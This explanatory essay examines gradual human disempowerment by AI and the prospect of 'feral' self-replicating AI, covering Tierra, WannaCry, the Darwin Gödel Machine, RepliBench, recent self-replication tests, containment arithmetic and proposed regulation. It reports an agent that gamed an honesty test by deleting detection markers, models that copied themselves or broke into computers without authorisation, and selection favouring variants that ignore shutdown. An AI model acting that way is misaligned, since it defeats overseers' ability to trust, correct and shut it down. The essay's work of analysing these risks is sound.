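The standard reply to Leontief is that humans, unlike horses, own the machines, choose the government and buy what firms produce. Even if machines did all the work, the income would go to their owners, who are people, and governments could tax it to support everyone else.

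### Whether people's protections depend on their work

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues answered this reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to take it. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they expect the main cause to be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions".

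They argue that people are protected partly because others need their work. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines supply the revenue and carry out its orders, citizens can still vote, but the government has less reason to look after them. Property rights also depend on the government's willingness to enforce them. Customers without wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to serve them. Each loss can make the next more likely, since people with little influence will find it harder to win a share of the machines' income.

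Countries that live on oil are a partial precedent. Their rulers depend less on taxing citizens' work, and many allow their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while spreading the benefits widely. Institutions that people built while their work was needed can evidently survive the arrival of a large source of income that needs few workers. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, though, so the example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive in a society that needs hardly anyone's labour.

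#### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, published the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages and that governments may then care less about most citizens. But he denies that this would disempower everyone. He argues that humans would still own the capital, and that if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent.

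Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few owners, executives and officials. He sees no reason why they would lose it unless their AI systems were misaligned. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose out, but it doesn't show that people who own no machines would be safe. Tractors did not disempower farmers, who owned and profited from them, but this did not help the horses. If a few people owned all the useful machines, everyone else would depend on the owners' goodwill or on a government that no longer needed workers.

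Kulveit replied that formal ownership may also mean less than Davidson supposes. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Owners of AI companies might likewise keep legal ownership while institutions run by machines pursued their own aims. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but English kings lost that power through open conflict rather than gradual change. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

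Giving everyone an AI adviser loyal to them might help people see what was happening and defend their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply to this proposal, points out that states and corporations also pursue goals. If they get equally good advisers, citizens may be no better off relative to them.

#### Whether people would resist

Davidson also thinks that a gradual loss of power would leave time to respond. Similarly, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and his colleagues include only feedback that worsens the loss of power and leave out feedback that could stop it. People whose livelihoods are threatened organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds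 that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably take different paths.

He is right that a forecast in which nobody fights back is implausible, but his historical examples are less encouraging. Machine-breaking did not stop the spread of textile machinery, and he accepts that its direct effects were often brief. Strikes also depend on employers needing workers, and Kulveit and his colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. A writers' strike hurts a studio that needs writers, but if horses had refused to plough in 1950, farmers would have bought tractors sooner. Workers can therefore bargain for shares, taxes or legal guarantees far more effectively while employers still need them.

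### Income, influence and life

Horses lost their work and upkeep at nearly the same time as their numbers fell, because the same owners decided whether to use, feed and breed them. For people, one of these losses can happen without the others.

A retired person has no wage but may have a pension and a vote, and a king can live in luxury with hardly any power. Losing a wage matters more when it leaves someone with only one other source of support. A pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing to live on, whereas a worker who loses their savings can still earn.

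*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how job losses from AI could lead to deaths. AI systems become capable and widespread, they push people out of paid work, and those people can no longer afford what they need to survive. They would die only if nobody else met those needs, so the study recommends making sure that the needs are met. Wealthy countries already support millions of people who do not work. Kulveit and his critics disagree about whether those countries would continue to do so if most people had neither work nor influence.

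Another difference is that nobody breeds people to order, so a fall in demand for their labour cannot reduce births as directly as it did among horses. It could still have some effect, since fewer Americans had children during the Great Depression.

### What humans and machines could both need

Machines could reduce people's access to resources in two ways. They could make human work less valuable, as tractors did with horses' work, or they could use so much of a resource that people can no longer afford it, as Moravec predicted. Current evidence about paid work bears on the first possibility, and evidence about energy and land bears on the second.

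The evidence so far on how AI affects paid work is mixed. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied Danish workers in eleven occupations that seemed suited to chatbots, and found no detectable effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. But using American payroll records, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of this. The Danish data also predate most of the systems that can work alone for hours, so they provide little evidence about the effects of those systems.

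Data centres and households already draw on the same electricity supply. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that consumption. The local effects can be much larger. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern American states, holds auctions to secure enough power stations. In the 2024 auction the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and the market's independent monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres. Households pay part of the increase through their bills.

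This resembles Moravec's mechanism on a small scale, but a higher bill is much less serious than being unable to buy electricity at all. The bidders are also companies that expect people to pay for their services, and governments can make data centres pay for their own power stations or give households priority in a shortage.

Machines take up very little land. The data centre campus that Meta announced for Louisiana in 2024 had a site of about 2,250 acres. A thousand such campuses would cover 2.25 million acres, about one-fortieth of the cropland that fed American horses and mules in 1915. Power stations, solar farms and mines would add to that, and a single campus can greatly affect its neighbours. On present figures, though, machines are much more likely to harm people through lost wages than through a shortage of land.

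## What changes when software copies itself

Tractors and data centres multiply only when people build more of them, but a program that copied itself would multiply without anyone deciding to make more. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay replies that computers would have to copy themselves without human help and keep getting better at copying themselves.

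To evolve outside human control, a population of programs must copy itself without anyone deciding that it should, and it must meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal success. It also needs its own supply of computers and electricity, and money if it cannot get these for free, because a program can't copy itself unless a computer is running it. Biologists seldom list this requirement, since wild animals find their own food. For software it may be the hardest to meet, because people own nearly all the computers and pay for the power.

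Selection among AI systems that met all these requirements would be blind. The systems would be feral, since people bred their ancestors. No known system meets all the requirements, but several meet some.

### Parasites in a closed computer

Around 1990 the American ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs evolved and copied themselves into free memory. The programs shared the memory and took turns on the processor. Tierra occasionally altered instructions at random, and when the memory filled up it deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Ray didn't select programs or set them a test, so the fittest were those that left the most copies.

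His first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. If copying time is proportional to length, a parasite can make 16 copies in the time its host makes nine. But parasites cannot reproduce where hosts are scarce, so they lost their advantage as they spread. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary in The Brighter Side of News, hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared later, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

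Tierra shows that selfish traits can evolve among programs too simple to want anything, and that such evolution can depend heavily on its surroundings. Ray's simulated computer supplied the programs with memory and processing time, and they could not escape because no other machine could run their code. The programs did not grow steadily more complex. Much of their evolution produced shorter programs that copied themselves faster.

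A later system, Avida, gave each program its own protected memory and rewarded programs for solving logic problems. When researchers added parasites, the contest between parasites and hosts repeatedly led to more complex functions. Avida is closer to breeding than Tierra is, because people decided which problems earned a reward.

### Computer viruses

Unlike Tierra's programs, computer viruses have access to real machines. They run on other people's computers, and the owners pay for the electricity. Boudry calls viruses the closest analogue to feral AI.

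Most computer viruses do not evolve, because their copies are identical. Some rewrite their own code each time they spread, but the changes usually disguise the virus without altering what it does. Improvements come from the people who write the viruses. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help), infected millions of machines starting in late 2008. Its creators released better versions over the following months.

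Selection can still act on a worm if something else supplies the variation. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and encrypted their files for ransom. Each copy first tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address, which halted most of the outbreak, but altered copies that ignored the address kept spreading. In 2019 the security company Sophos found that the most common versions still circulating ignored the address, and that a damaged component prevented them from encrypting anything.

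People probably made the first of these alterations by hand, but nobody had to choose which copies spread. The measure that stopped the original worm favored copies it could not stop. The damage may also have helped, since an owner who has lost no files has little reason to clean the computer. Myxomatosis became milder among Australian rabbits in a similar way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, can improve itself, which a virus can rarely do. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, has a language model rewrite that agent's code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that work join the archive and may become parents of later versions. Because the agents are rewriting coding agents,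 getting better at coding can also make later improvements easier.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The system changed only the code around the language model.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the Darwin Gödel Machine is "edging closer" to evolution outside human control. Boudry rightly replies that people do the selecting, since they chose the two tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and an agent's scores on them largely determine whether it has offspring. The agents also exist only inside the experiment.

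The researchers chose the tests and controlled every step of reproduction, but they still did not get everything they wanted. In a separate trial, they tried to breed agents that would less often claim to have used a software tool when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

### The ecosystem scenario

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are most worried about AI systems that could spread like viruses and improve themselves like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but without anyone setting the tests. In this ecosystem scenario, variants become common because they persist, take resources or evade restrictions. Müller and colleagues expect such selection to produce cheats, parasites and deceivers, even among programs as simple as Tierra's.

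On their account, neither malice nor great intelligence is necessary. The rabies virus alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier life just by living as they did.

They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because it could pass on what it learns. An AI system could write a lesson into notes, code or weights that its copies receive, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he builds at work. *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* (Digital Trends, 2026) describes a simple test of this by Anthropic. Copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate reportedly rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. In Price's equation, this kind of gain counts as redesign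 and does not require selection.

AI systems could also borrow code that already works. Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Similarly, a language model might identify an ability it lacks and find a program for it in a public code library. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection that complex adaptations need thousands of generations, because programmers have already developed the complex programs.

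But both shortcuts make the process less like natural selection. A system that can plan its own improvements resembles an engineer more than a bacterium, so what we know about parasites may be less useful for predicting its behavior. This difference is less reassuring than it would be if people did the planning, as they do with aircraft, because the machine might use its foresight to spread.

In the third part of the scenario, people try to stop such systems. Müller and his colleagues argue that any imperfect control over evolving AI will select for the ability to get around it, just as antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

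The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also argues that because AI and humanity share some resources, an efficient self-copying system will "sooner or later" divert what humans need to survive. The competition equations do not support so general a conclusion, because the outcome depends on how far the two sides' needs overlap. A program that runs on hijacked televisions, for example, will run out of televisions long before it reduces the supply of farmland. To threaten the food supply by competition, it would have to control power stations and factories and keep expanding them.

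### How near it is

According to the summary in The Brighter Side of News, the April 2026 paper said that no known agent could fully replicate itself. It named two thresholds that AI had not crossed, because people still maintain the machines it runs on and companies' deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

By July, Müller and colleagues were stressing how much AI could already do. They cited one experiment in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which models had made unauthorised copies by breaking into computers. They accepted that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that the abilities could make evolution possible.

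In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that separately test the skills a model needs to copy itself. These are obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for long periods. The models tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. They were good at obtaining computing power but worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

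The AI Security Institute also warned that a model able to do every component might still fail at the whole task. If each of four steps works 80 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, all four work only 41 per cent of the time. Software can partly overcome this by trying again. At 41 per cent, a program needs about two and a half attempts per copy on average, which may be enough if failed attempts do not get it detected.

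More recent tests have covered the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reported success in up to 81 per cent of attempts on vulnerable test machines, compared with 6 per cent at best for leading models of the previous generation. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the higher rate by installing copies of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than copies of itself, so the offspring did not inherit the parent's abilities. A model whose maker keeps its weights secret cannot start a lineage of its own unless it or someone else obtains those weights.

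Small models with public weights do not face that barrier. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggested that such models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach that level by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman expected a population of these copies to grow slowly, doubling over days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

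*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) reported mixed reactions from outside experts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm that could improvise might be difficult to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

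The test conditions differed from those on the open internet. Researchers supplied the networks, and no defenders were looking for the copies. The Straits Times, in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, notes that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. A program on the internet would have to last for months while owners unplugged devices and manufacturers corrected faults. Copying itself once would be only an early step, much as germination is for a seed, and most seeds that germinate die before producing seeds of their own.

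Real incidents have also stopped short of independent reproduction. AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of the ones meant to hold them, as in the attack on Hugging Face. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes both from full escape, which it describes as hypothetical but perhaps near.

### Whether defenders could contain feral AI

Boudry expects feral AI to appear at some point, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose, and he accepts that people would probably never eradicate it. But he predicts an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between hackers and antivirus companies, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Security experts would learn to recognise feral systems, and obedient AI would help to hunt them down.

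A hypothetical case helps test this against Müller's point about resistance. The number of devices infected by a feral program grows by 15 per cent a day, doubling about every five days. Unchecked, the program spreads from one device to a million in about 100 days. Defenders then begin cleaning 20 per cent of infected devices each day. The total now changes by a factor of 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92 a day, so it falls by 8 per cent daily.

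One of the million copies, however, is harder to detect, and defenders clean only 10 per cent of its descendants each day. Their number therefore grows by a factor of 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 a day. After about four months, only a little over a hundred infected devices remain, and half of them carry the resistant type. Without further action, the resistant type would reach a million devices more than nine months later.

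Müller and his colleagues are therefore right that imperfect control favours resistance, but imperfect control can still work. At this rate of growth, any variant declines if defenders remove just over 13 per cent of its copies each day, and in this case they have months to improve their methods. Vaccination against smallpox never reached everyone, yet the virus died out in the 1970s without evolving a way around the vaccine.

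The result depends heavily on how fast the program copies itself. If it doubled every day, defenders would have to remove more than half of all copies daily to reduce their number. The result also depends on the defenders' access to infected devices. Office computers receive security updates regularly, but many cheap televisions and cameras never do, and their owners may not notice an infection. In 2025 Google sued the operators of a network of more than 10 million infected devices, many of them Android television boxes, but a feral program would have no human operators to sue.

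The past successes Boudry cites also come from an era when malware could not improvise. An ordinary worm works only on the systems its author planned for. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, so a variant shut out of one kind of device might work out how to use another. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. That is a fair view of how such a program would spread, but less so of its ability to improvise.

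#### Life after domestication

Domestication could make escaped AI less dangerous. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive in the wild, although many establish themselves anyway. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. On this view, AI bred to be helpful would stay fairly docile after escaping.

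A model that copies itself might stay docile for a while. But only some variants would establish themselves, and being helpful would no longer get them copied. A model that obeyed a request to shut down would leave fewer successors than one that ignored it. The first models to spread might never have been docile, since someone who released a model on purpose could remove its safety training first.

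Müller and his colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. They replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

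#### What feral AI would depend on

Boudry adds that feral AI would not end the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The chytrid fungus is a reason not to rely on this, since it survives on bullfrogs while it kills rarer frogs. The danger to a host depends mainly on what the parasite needs to keep spreading.

A feral program's hosts would be computers, which people make, power and replace. A program that caused society to collapse would therefore soon run short of hosts, which creates some selection pressure for variants that do little damage. This pressure protects people much less from harm that doesn't cut off the electricity, such as theft, blackmail or interference with hospitals. Selection also acts only on how well variants spread in present conditions, so a variant that spread well this month could still bring down the power grid it will need next month.

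Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond. He finds this implausible because nothing else in evolution behaves that way. Slow spread through household devices would fit his view. But people could also gradually lose their ability to respond if they came to rely on AI defenders they could not check.

### Measuring the ability to evolve

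Regulators would like to know how close a system is to evolving outside human control. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" based on five properties. The table shows which of these properties the systems described above have, with WannaCry as the example of a worm.

| Property | Tierra | WannaCry | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes copies without human help | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only inside an experiment that people run |
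| Passes on changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of variation | Random changes | Mostly people's edits | A language model's rewriting |
| Source of selection | Competition for memory and processing time | Security measures and the number of vulnerable computers | Tests that people chose |
| Access to the outside world | None | Any vulnerable computer it can reach | Very limited |

Tierra's programs could not spread beyond the virtual computer they ran in. WannaCry spread across real networks but could not improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine can improve its agents, but people provide the tests and the computers. A system that generated variations as the Darwin Gödel Machine does and had WannaCry's access to computers would have every property on the list.

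Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, much as pedigree breeders do. The records would cover instructions, stored memories, tools and any changes to the weights. An agent may change a great deal while its underlying model stays the same. They cite Continual Harness, a system whose agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. A regulator who tested only the original model would miss these revisions.

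They also propose limits on release. An agent should not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers should be able to revoke any variant and should test shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are clear, but they are mostly prohibitions rather than the measurable thresholds Rana and Singh had called for. A natural measure would be the average number of working copies that each copy leaves. If that number stays below one, the population dies out, however clever its members are. Researchers can estimate it in a closed network, but an estimate for the open internet would be uncertain, and nobody could safely check it by experiment.

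Müller and his colleagues recommend similar measures, including human approval before an AI system can install itself anywhere. Such rules would constrain companies much more than people who have already downloaded a model, but they might still delay the first feral population, giving defenders time to secure the devices it would need.

### Merging instead of displacing

Other research suggests that humans and machines might evolve into a single organism, rather than one displacing the other. It builds on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which Szathmáry set out with John Maynard Smith in 1995. In some of these rare transitions, separate organisms combined into a larger one that then reproduced as a unit. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from a partnership between two microbes.

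Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could be another major evolutionary transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) doubts that their evidence is enough, since growing complexity and teamwork also occur in ordinary evolution, but it agrees that a true symbiosis of humans and machines would qualify.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) explains how such a transition might begin. Two partners become a unit of selection if pairs of them meet Lewontin's conditions as wholes. Outside circumstances, which Rainey calls a scaffold, can bring this about even for partners that have no tendency to cooperate.

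His group demonstrated a scaffold with bacteria. They put equal numbers of red and green cells, alike except that the green ones grew slightly faster, into 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities with the most even mixture, both colours survived, because selection between communities overcame the green cells' advantage within them. Rainey expects that with more time the cells would evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves, making the scaffold unnecessary.

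For humans and AI, the scaffold could be a society in which everyone carries an AI device and children's devices start with software copied from their parents'. Each family would then pass down its own combination of genes and software. If some combinations led to more surviving children, selection would act on the two together, and people and devices would come to depend on each other more. Rainey worries that someone could deliberately impose such an arrangement for bad ends.

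Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They argue that AI already influences what people see, choose and believe, and that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into an integrated individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the idea as still speculative.

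Dependence would not be enough unless the partnership were also heritable. At present, children do not inherit their parents' AI. They use whatever companies are selling, so families differ little in the AI they use. Companies also replace their models every year or so, while a human generation lasts more than 25 years, so a parent's software would be long out of date before a grandchild could receive it. Unless this changes, AI will influence human evolution as part of the environment, like medicine or farming, without becoming part of what evolves.

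Humans could also lose their independence in a merger. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. They are now found in nearly every animal and plant, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live outside a cell.
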